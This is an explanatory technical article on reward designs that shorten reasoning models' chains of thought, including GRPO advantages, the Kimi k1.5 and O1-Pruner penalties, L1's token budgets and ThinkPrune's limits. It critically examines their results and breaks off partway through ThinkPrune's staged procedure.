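# Length penalties and length-controlled reinforcement learning for reasoning models

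## Why reasoning models write too much and how a reward can discourage it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. These steps are the model's chain of thought, and developers measure their length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every token takes computing time, so a long chain of thought costs money and keeps the user waiting. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang et al., 2025), a survey of ways to cut the cost, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens that o1 generated.

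The steps are worth generating for hard mathematics and programming problems, but the same models also write at length about trivial questions. One remedy is more reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on length as well as correctness, the model can learn to write less. A length penalty is the part of the score that falls as the answer gets longer. Other designs set a target or maximum length, called a token budget, and score the model on keeping to it.

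### Overthinking

Overthinking means spending tokens that do not improve the answer or that make it worse. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the problem in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. The model reached the correct answer after 39 tokens but continued, producing 901 tokens and 13 separate solutions in total, including a subtraction to check the sum and conversions to binary and Roman numerals. About 96% of the tokens came after the first correct answer.

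The pattern held on three sets of school and competition mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. In the remaining cases, a later solution corrected a wrong first one, so the extra writing is sometimes useful. The models also re-solved easy problems more often than hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per response on the two easiest levels of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 3.9 on the two hardest.

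Some overthinking lowers accuracy as well as wasting tokens. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off chains of thought after each step and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They call overthinking "verbose" if the model reaches a right answer and keeps it, and "harmful" if the model later overturns it. In models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. That is an upper bound, since finding the stopping point requires knowing the correct answer, and a model that answers after every step gets many chances to be right by luck. Luck is probably not the main explanation, though, because harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. Existing early-stopping methods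 cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as answers get longer. It also notes that models often stop reasoning too early on hard problems, which is called underthinking. A careless length penalty risks making underthinking worse.

### Training on correctness alone

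Most of the designs build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a problem. GRPO takes the average score of a group of attempts instead, which is much cheaper. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same training problem, commonly 8 or 16. Each complete attempt, chain of thought included, is a sampled answer (papers call it a rollout).
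2. A program gives each answer a correctness reward: 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the length.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. It updates the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

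In short:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If a group of four answers has a correct one of 500 tokens, a correct one of 5,000 tokens and two wrong ones, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two correct answers get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter one.

This explains why training for correctness doesn't shorten answers, but not why answers often grow during training. Two papers attribute this growth to the way step 5 spreads the advantage over an answer's tokens, though they disagree about the direction of its effect. The original GRPO formula divides by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens is therefore discouraged a tenth as much per token as one of 500 tokens, so long wrong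 answers survive. The paper removed that division and the division by the standard deviation, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped producing ever longer answers.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training models of up to a trillion parameters, found the opposite: weighting every token equally made answers longer, and dividing by length kept their length flat. Both results could be right, though this explanation is a guess. Equal weighting reinforces long correct answers more in total, while dividing by length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Which effect is larger may depend on whether a model's long answers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

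The growth in answer length is clearer than its cause. *Ring-Zero* tracked easy questions that the model already got right on the first attempt and found that the answers kept getting longer as training continued, which it calls "length inertia". Raising the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but increased the reward only marginally.

### A price per token

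The simplest length penalty charges correct answers a fixed price for each token. In the notation of Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, where γ is the price:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Here is the same group of four at two prices.

| Sampled answer | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, γ = 0.0001 | Advantage | Reward, γ = 0.0002 | Advantage |
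|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | +1 | 0.95 | +1.48 | 0.90 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | +0.35 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.58 |

At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the ranking is what a designer would want, because training encourages both correct answers and favors the short one. Just above about 0.00014, the long correct answer's reward of around 0.3 falls below the group mean, so its advantage is negative and training discourages it. At 0.0002 its reward is 0, the same as a wrong answer's, and training discourages both equally.

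No single penalty per token suits all problems, either. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one. The small model that Peng and colleagues started from averaged 12,158 tokens per answer on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

*ExpThink* (2026) tested giving long correct answers zero reward, the same as wrong answers, again on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers became very short and accuracy fell. Raising the reward for long correct answers to 0.3 recovered only part of the lost accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) keeps the two scores apart by capping the penalty. A correct answer can lose at most a fraction α of its reward, with α below 1, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

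Wrong answers also distort the comparison between correct ones, because they pull down the mean without carrying any length cost. Peng and colleagues rearrange the algebra to show this. If p is the share of correct answers in the group, a correct answer's advantage before the division in step 4 is

(1 − p) − γ × (its length − p × mean length of correct answers)

In the group of four, the correct answers average 2,750 tokens, but the formula compares each of them to half that, 1,375. This makes the length penalty larger than it would be if correct answers were compared only with each other. The first term partly offsets this by giving correct answers more credit the rarer they are.

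### When every answer is right

Now suppose a group has two answers, both correct, of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. Under the correctness reward alone, both get a reward of 1, so neither differs from the mean and the model gets no signal. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.89. The mean is 0.895 and the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The 100-token difference now affects the advantages as much as the difference between right and wrong did in the first group. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

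Arora and Zanette found the same thing for larger groups. If every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, about 1.73, whatever α is. When they trained with this division, length dropped fast and accuracy dropped sharply, and they left the division out of their method.

Such groups arise mostly on easy problems, which the model solves every time. Dividing by the standard deviation skews the advantages even without a length penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups where nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, have a small standard deviation and so get large advantages. In a group of 16, a single wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87, whereas each wrong answer gets −1 if half the group is wrong.

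Some training recipes drop groups in which every answer is correct. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This discards nothing useful when training for correctness, but with a length penalty it would discard the problems on which shortening looks safest.

Removing the division doesn't make a length penalty safe, because subtracting the mean can cause harm by itself. In *Think Twice*, a single researcher's report on building two small models, Vollmer (2026) gave a reward of 1 to correct answers up to the median length of the group's correct answers, 0.5 to longer correct ones, and 0 to wrong ones. Vollmer divided by the spread over the whole batch, so tiny differences within one group could not produce large advantages. But the group's mean reward is about 0.75 times its share of correct answers.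 Once that share passes two thirds, which takes 11 correct answers in a group of 16, the mean exceeds 0.5 and every correct answer longer than the median has a negative advantage.

Vollmer appears to have seen this effect in training. After 40 steps, the model scored 43.94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a median of 1,122 tokens. By step 78, with more groups past the threshold, it scored 34.34% with a median of 676 tokens. The algebra is solid, but the evidence linking it to the drop in accuracy is mainly the timing, since Vollmer did not repeat the run with a corrected reward.

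The results of the plain per-token penalty fit the picture of pressure falling on easy problems. Peng and colleagues applied it with standard GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average answer shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the 2025 AIME, length fell by only 16%, and accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%. (Training without a penalty, under a slightly different algorithm, did better on both, with 85.1% and 25.0%.)

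Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty on length is too lenient on easy problems and too harsh on hard ones. Their own results look more like the reverse, which is what dividing by the standard deviation would produce. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same pattern in models trained with Arora and Zanette's method, with heavy compression on easy problems and little restraint on hard ones. That method drops the division but still scales each answer's length by the spread within its group.

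### Controlling length without training

Budget forcing, introduced in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), controls the length of reasoning while the model is running and leaves the model itself unchanged. The software can cut the thinking short by inserting the marker that ends it, which makes the model give its current best answer. It can also extend the thinking by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model was about to stop after counting two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it recounted and found three. Extending the thinking raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, but the gains flattened by the sixth extension, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

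Forcing a model to reason for much longer can lower its accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same method on smaller models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. Forcing a model to stop early can interrupt a derivation, because the model has not learned to reach its answer in fewer steps. Training with a length-dependent reward is meant to teach it to do so.

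Rewards that discourage length differ in what they compare an answer's length with and in how they score wrong answers. The per-token penalty in effect compares the length with zero on every problem, whereas Kimi k1.5 and O1-Pruner use the lengths the model usually produces, and L1 and ThinkPrune use a token budget. Some designs give all wrong answers the same score, while others score a short wrong answer higher than a long one.

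## Rewarding answers that are shorter than the model's usual ones: Kimi k1.5 and O1-Pruner

No single penalty per token suits every problem, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues. Two designs from January 2025 instead compare an answer's length with the model's usual length for the same problem. Kimi k1.5 uses the lengths of the other answers in the group for this comparison, while O1-Pruner uses the average length of the model's answers from before this training began.

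### The Kimi k1.5 penalty

The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its penalty in a technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025). During reinforcement learning the model's answers grew much longer. Accuracy rose too, but very long answers were expensive both in training and in use, so Moonshot added a length reward. It depends on the shortest and longest answers in the group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

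A correct answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ or 0, whichever is lower, so it can be penalized for being long but isn't rewarded for being short. If all the answers have the same length, their length reward is 0. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Its training algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

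Here is a group of four, using a weight of 1 for illustration.

| Sampled answer | λ | Length reward | Total reward | Total minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training encourages both correct answers, the shorter one more strongly, and discourages the long wrong answer most. As long as the weight stays below 2, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

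The trouble starts when the answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose all four answers above are wrong. The correctness reward alone would give no signal, but now the 5,000-token attempt scores −0.5 and the rest score 0, so the only lesson from a problem the model can't solve is to write less. (*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) got better results from a length reward on correct answers only.)

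Suppose instead that a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. Their length rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, exactly what answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would get. So the formula, like dividing by the standard deviation on easy problems, turns a trivial difference in length into a large push. The effect is milder here, because a smaller weight on the length reward does shrink the push. A single very long answer has the opposite effect. If the longest answer in the group has 21,000 tokens, correct answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens earn 0.5 and 0.45, so the formula barely distinguishes them.

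Because the scale is relative, it keeps favoring shorter answers however short they become. If training halves every length, a 500-token answer earns the 0.5 that a 1,000-token answer earned before, and the longest answer still loses 0.5. Answers stop getting shorter only when someone stops the training or when the loss of correctness reward outweighs the gain from brevity.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, argue that any reward that compares answers within a group encourages answers that are too short, particularly on simple questions. Their direct evidence comes from Arora and Zanette's method, which also compares lengths within a group. Early in training with that method, accuracy fell while the total reward rose. It's reasonable to expect the same of Kimi's formula, but they did not show it.

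How serious all this is depends on the penalty's weight, which Moonshot's report never states. The report also doesn't compare training with and without the penalty. Its ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) cover model size, the training algorithm and the order of the problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* varied the strength of a different length penalty and found that at 1.0 answers became much shorter but accuracy gained little over the starting model. Weakening the penalty let answers grow and accuracy improve, up to a plateau, and the final setting was 0.33. That number doesn't carry over to Kimi's formula, but a developer copying the formula would need to run a similar search.

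### Starting the penalty late

In preliminary experiments, Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow down the early part of training. It therefore trained without the penalty first and then switched it on at a constant strength. (The report calls this a gradual warm-up, though what it describes is a single switch.)

The likely reason is that a length penalty can only choose among answers the model already produces. A model that rarely solves a problem needs to try things, and many of its first successes will be long. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows this on a toy task, computing the product of a list of inputs. After 50,000 steps of initial training, a model could produce correct answers of medium length, and reinforcement learning with a length penalty made it accurate and fast. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty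 failed when it started from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The support is indirect because the delay in that experiment came before reinforcement learning, while Moonshot's came partway through it.

By 2026 Moonshot had changed its approach. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid length limits often could not make good use of extra tokens later, even on problems that needed them. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits within a length limit for that problem, but the limit applies only where the model's accuracy has reached a threshold. In the other, the model may write up to the full maximum length. Moonshot sets each problem's limit once, at the start, from the lengths of the model's correct answers.

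This addresses two weaknesses of the 2025 formula. The length target no longer changes as answers get shorter, and the model is not pushed to shorten its answers to problems it mostly fails. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on accuracy. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions.

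### Long2short

Moonshot reused the 2025 length penalty in a separate phase, "long2short", to train a model that does well with short answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it picked the checkpoint with the best balance of accuracy and length. It then trained that checkpoint further with the length penalty and a much lower cap on answer length. The cap penalizes overlong answers even if they would have reached the right result.

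*Kimi k1.5* compares this with three cheaper methods:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Moonshot preferred the shortest correct answer and rejected longer ones, including correct answers 1.5 times longer.
- In shortest-answer fine-tuning, the model answers each question eight times and then trains on the shortest correct answer.
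- Weight merging averages the weights of a long-answer model and a short-answer model, with no training at all.

Long2short reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for its length. It scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens, while DeepSeek V3 scored 39.2% and GPT-4o 9.3%, though neither is a reasoning model. The report plots the results of the methods that need less compute but doesn't give the numbers, and it includes shortest-answer fine-tuning only on top of a merged model. Long2short reinforcement learning also introduced the penalty and the lower cap together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

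The full long-answer model scored 77.5% on the same test, about 17 points above long2short's 60.8%. Shortening could have lowered accuracy by much less than that, because long2short started from a separately chosen checkpoint that apparently scored well below 77.5% before any shortening. In the report's chart, that checkpoint appears on an accuracy axis with marks only up to 60%.

### O1-Pruner's length test

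Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, first tested whether a model's longer answers are more accurate than its shorter ones. They took 64 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and had two open reasoning models, Marco-o1 (7 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B-Preview, answer each one 512 times. For each problem they sorted the answers into four bands by length, then averaged each band's accuracy over all the problems.

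| Model | Shortest band | Second | Third | Longest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 81.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% | 75.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 44.9% | 49.9% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The paper describes a "consistent trend" of shorter answers being more accurate, and calls the waste in longer ones "length disharmony". Marco-o1 fits that trend, but QwQ was most accurate in the second-shortest length band and least accurate, by a small margin, in the shortest. On individual problems, accuracy could peak in any band.

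QwQ's problems were probably also harder. The paper says it "filtered out hard samples first", which probably means it kept the hard problems rather than removing them, since QwQ scores 90.6% on the full MATH test but only 45–50% here. If so, the QwQ row suggests that the shortest answers are not the best ones on problems a model struggles with.

Even the Marco-o1 row doesn't show that shortening answers makes them more accurate. Comparing answers to the same problem rules out the explanation that harder problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes. But an early wrong turn often makes an attempt longer, because the model backtracks and tries again, and also makes it more likely to fail. Luo and colleagues explain the trend by saying that a short answer usually means the model found a good path quickly. Making an attempt stop sooner after a wrong turn would not put it on that path.

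*Kimi k1.5* finds the opposite correlation, with accuracy and average length rising together during training. Both results can be true, because the O1-Pruner test compares attempts by the same model, while *Kimi k1.5* compares a model at different stages of training. The O1-Pruner test shows only that both models already produce many correct answers at the short end of their range, which training can select.

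### Deriving the O1-Pruner reward

Luo and colleagues seek to make answers as short as possible relative to the original model's, under the constraint that accuracy doesn't fall below the original model's. They derive the reward from this constrained problem in three steps.

1. Measure brevity as the original model's length divided by the new answer's length, minus 1. An answer of the usual length scores 0, and one of half that length scores 1.
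2. Replace the accuracy constraint with a term in the reward, namely a weight λ times the difference between the new answer's accuracy and the original model's. (This λ has nothing to do with Kimi's.)
3. Estimate the original model's length and accuracy on each problem by averaging over a batch of its answers.

The result is

reward = L_ref ÷ L − 1 + λ × (A − A_ref)

where L is the answer's length, A is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and L_ref and A_ref are the original model's averages on that problem.

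A real constraint on accuracy would hold however much shorter the answers became, whereas the fixed λ that replaces it only sets how much lost accuracy a given reduction in length can offset. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts its weight automatically during training, but it maximizes accuracy and constrains average length.

Luo and colleagues also simplified training by generating all the answers beforehand from the original model, 16 per problem for Marco-o1 and 12 for QwQ on 5,000 MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes, which is slow when answers are long. Their training uses only this fixed collection, making the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The reward already compares each answer with the model's average, so it serves directly as the advantage.

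### When a short wrong answer wins

Take a problem on which the original model averages 1,000 tokens and is right 75% of the time, with λ = 2.

| Answer | Length term | Accuracy term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 250 tokens | +3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The wrong answer of 250 tokens gets the same reward as the correct one of 500. On this problem, any wrong answer under 400 tokens has a positive reward, so training encourages it. This happens because the length term divides by L. The term never falls below -1, however long the answer is, but it has no upper limit for short answers and reaches 9 at 100 tokens.

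This is worse on hard problems. The paper correctly argues that a correct answer to a hard problem earns a larger accuracy bonus, but a wrong answer also receives a smaller penalty. If the original model is right only 25% of the time, a wrong answer earns a positive reward when it is shorter than 667 tokens. If the original model is never right, every wrong answer of below-average length earns a positive reward.

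In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) put O1-Pruner's length term into a variant of GRPO and scored different kinds of answers to 200 mathematics questions. They limited the length term to between −1 and 1, which removes the unlimited bonus. Wrong five-token answers with no reasoning still had an average advantage of 0.04, while partly correct attempts of about 457 tokens that ended in a wrong answer had −1.28. The five-token answers were artificial, so the result shows what the reward favors, not what a model would learn to do.

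In the original method, much of the protection comes from training only on a fixed collection of answers that the original model wrote. The model can't earn ever larger bonuses by producing ever shorter guesses during training, and a reasoning model probably seldom stops after a quarter of its usual length. The update rule also stops encouraging an answer once its probability has risen a set amount above its probability under the original model. The same reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses fresh answers each round, would lack the protection of the fixed collection and would need a limit like Han and colleagues'.

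A larger λ also helps. The instructions for O1-Pruner's code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *o1-pruner* page, set λ to 5 in their example for QwQ. At that setting, the 250-token wrong answer earns −0.75, and only wrong answers shorter than about 210 tokens earn a positive reward.

### Results, and a missing comparison

Luo and colleagues tested the trained models on MATH, GSM8K and mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The averages were:

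| Method | Marco-o1 accuracy | Marco-o1 tokens | QwQ accuracy | QwQ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.4% | 932 | 88.2% | 1,717 |
| Prompt asking for a fast solution | 69.9% | 874 | 88.1% | 1,411 |
| Fine-tuning on the two shortest correct answers | 73.3% | 880 | 88.5% | 1,620 |
| DPO | 72.3% | 650 | 88.9% | 1,575 |
| O1-Pruner | 76.8% | 554 | 89.3% | 1,121 |

O1-Pruner shortened answers by about 41% for Marco-o1 and 35% for QwQ, and both models became slightly more accurate. Average inference time on MATH fell from about two minutes to just over one for Marco-o1, and from nearly six minutes to about four for QwQ.

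Whether shortening caused the gain in accuracy is harder to say. Luo and colleagues retrained Marco-o1 with different values of λ:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Tokens | 527 | 532 | 554 | 656 |
| Combined score | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

At λ = 0 the reward ignores correctness, yet Marco-o1's accuracy still rose by 1.4 points. Its shorter answers were already correct more often, so rewarding short answers indirectly rewards correct ones. QwQ showed no such pattern in the length test, so λ = 0 might well do more harm there.

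Most of the gain appeared only once the reward included correctness. Luo and colleagues also split the training problems into three sets by difficulty. Training on harder problems gave longer answers and higher accuracy, while training on the easiest gave shorter answers and no gain in accuracy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to solve hard problems, which ordinary training on correctness also teaches. The paper has no model trained on correctness alone, so it can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the length reward.

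Han and colleagues did run that comparison, using their GRPO version of the length term on four small models. Adding the term cut average length by 12–41% compared with the same training without it. Average accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points for three of them and by 5.3 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their models already wrote fairly short answers, so there was less waste to remove than in QwQ. Still, their results suggest that the length term itself slightly lowers accuracy, even though O1-Pruner improved accuracy over the original models.

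The combined score in the λ table is O1-Pruner's own measure, the Accuracy-Efficiency Score. It takes the percentage reduction in length and adds three times the percentage gain in accuracy, or subtracts five times the percentage loss. The ranking depends on this choice of weights. If accuracy gains were counted once instead of three times, λ = 1 would score higher than λ = 2. Han and colleagues multiply accuracy gains by five, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

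The results table in the O1-Pruner paper also contains a mistake. Where a rival method lost accuracy, the stated formula subtracts five times the loss, but the printed score matches adding three times the loss. Under the stated formula, the fast-solution prompt's average on Marco-o1 falls from 0.20 to about −0.12, and DPO's falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. O1-Pruner's own scores don't change, so its lead is larger than the paper reports.

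## Training a model to keep to a token budget: L1 and ThinkPrune

Training with the Kimi k1.5 penalty or O1-Pruner shortens a model's output by an amount that depends on the reward weights and on when training stops. L1 and ThinkPrune, both from spring 2025, use a token budget instead. L1 puts the budget in the prompt, so a user can change it for each question. ThinkPrune sets a token limit during training and gives no reward if the model hasn't finished its answer within that limit.

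*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, found that R1 did not reliably keep to a token budget stated in its prompt. The paper also describes a small experiment that trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. That model kept to its budget consistently only when the reward penalized deviations from it.

### L1's exact-length reward

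Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, end each training problem with the instruction "Think for N tokens." They draw N at random from 100 to 4,000, so the model practises with short and long budgets. Their training method, Length Controlled Policy Optimization, uses this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |N − length|

With N = 1,000, the rewards are:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 |
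| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.85 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.4 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.6 |

The reward penalizes answers for being too short as well as too long, so it can encourage padding. If the target N is 4,000, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns −0.05, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens. For this to happen, the correct answer must miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens, which is possible only for targets near the ends of the range.

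Aiming at a target does help when every answer to a problem is correct. A length penalty would keep pushing the model towards shorter answers, but this reward stops pushing once answers reach the requested length, N. Likewise, a problem the model always fails trains it to write the requested amount rather than less.

### The maximum-length reward

A user who only wants to limit cost has no use for padding. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained the first model, L1-Exact, further to produce L1-Max, which treats N as a ceiling. Its prompt, as reproduced in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), ends with "Think for maximum N tokens." The reward is

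reward = correctness × clip(α × (N − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The paper gives α as 0.0003 for the exact-length reward. If α is the same here and N is 2,000, correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

The reward changes gradually around the budget. A correct answer that just meets the budget earns 0.5, and each token saved below it adds 0.0003. This slope is deliberate, because the model is meant to save tokens where it can. The 0.5 ensures that a correct answer slightly over budget still earns more than a wrong one, and the slope gives GRPO reward differences to learn from. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 at 1,667 tokens below the budget, after which shortening the answer earns nothing more. With a budget of 4,000, every correct answer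 under about 2,333 tokens earns the full reward. With a budget below 1,667, a shorter correct answer always earns more than a longer one.

Where the reward isn't clipped, it is again a fixed penalty per token, plus an allowance that grows with N. If every answer in a group is correct, subtracting the group's mean cancels the allowance, so the advantages are the same for a budget of 2,000 as for one of 3,000. The budget affects the advantages only if some answers are wrong or the reward is clipped. This reward alone might therefore be a weak way to teach a model what N means, which would make the earlier exact-length training important. Aggarwal and Welleck also kept some exact-length prompts in this phase and scored them with the original reward.

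### How well L1 works

Both versions started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers had already trained it by reinforcement learning on the same 40,000 mathematics problems, with a context limit of 24,000 tokens for the problem and answer together. L1-Exact was trained for 700 more steps, and L1-Max for another 120. The limit was reduced to 4,000 tokens in training and 8,000 in testing to save computing power.

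On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. Answers that are too long and too short cancel out in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at larger budgets. On unfamiliar tasks, the average length was off by 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. The largest errors came with large budgets on knowledge questions, where more reasoning helps little.

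At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing. However, Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the original DeepScaleR, which hadn't been trained to write short answers. The result shows that training for short answers helps a great deal, but it doesn't show much about whether L1's particular reward is a good one.

A better comparison is with DeepScaleR after further training at 4,000 tokens without length control. L1-Exact scored about 1 point lower on average across the benchmarks, and L1-Max matched it. On the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, the gaps are larger:

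| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, original 24,000-token training | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| DeepScaleR, further trained at 4,000 tokens | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |

L1 trails the original model by about 5 to 6 points on the 2025 exam and 13 to 15 on the 2024 one. These scores contradict the paper's claim that one length setting "recovers the original base model's performance". Some of the loss comes from the shorter training context, which alone lowered the score by 8 points on the 2024 exam and 2 on the 2025 one. Aggarwal and Welleck expect training with a longer context to close the gap, but they did not test this.

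L1-Max beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, by 47.8% to 45.6% on four mathematics benchmarks. Its answers averaged 816 tokens, compared with 840 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the lead comes from the AMC, another American school competition, where L1-Max scored 59.2% and GPT-4o 51.8%. L1's training data included AMC problems. On the other three benchmarks the averages are almost equal, at 43.9% and 43.6%. The result is still impressive for such a small model, but L1, unlike GPT-4o, specializes in mathematics.

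According to a footnote to the results table, one model is "significantly contaminated", meaning that its training data probably contained test questions. That model is almost certainly Llama-3.3-70B, whose score fell from 27.3% on the 2024 AIME to 3.8% on the 2025 one. The comparison with GPT-4o looks unaffected, because the table uses the 2025 exam, on which GPT-4o scored higher than on the 2024 one.

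L1's reasoning also changes with the budget. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. In one example, L1-Exact had to find the maximum of an expression. With 512 tokens, it added 104,976 and 186,624 incorrectly, getting 391,600, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540.

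### ThinkPrune's shrinking limit

*THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes one change to ordinary training on correctness. It cuts off each sampled answer at a token limit and scores what remains. A correct final answer within the limit earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The prompt states the limit during training. The reward doesn't favor shorter answers within the limit, so under a limit of 2,000 tokens, correct answers of 500 and 1,900 tokens both earn 1.

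Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the model writes four correct answers, of 2,500, 3,500, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training encourages the two shorter answers and discourages the two longer ones as if they were wrong. If all four exceeded the limit, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. A tight limit at the start would therefore waste many of the harder problems.

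ThinkPrune tightens the limit in stages:

1. Train the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Test the checkpoints on the 2022 and 2023 AIME. Rule out any whose accuracy is more than 10% below the original model's in relative terms, so a model that started at 30% may fall to 27%.
3. Pick the remaining checkpoint with the shortest average answers.
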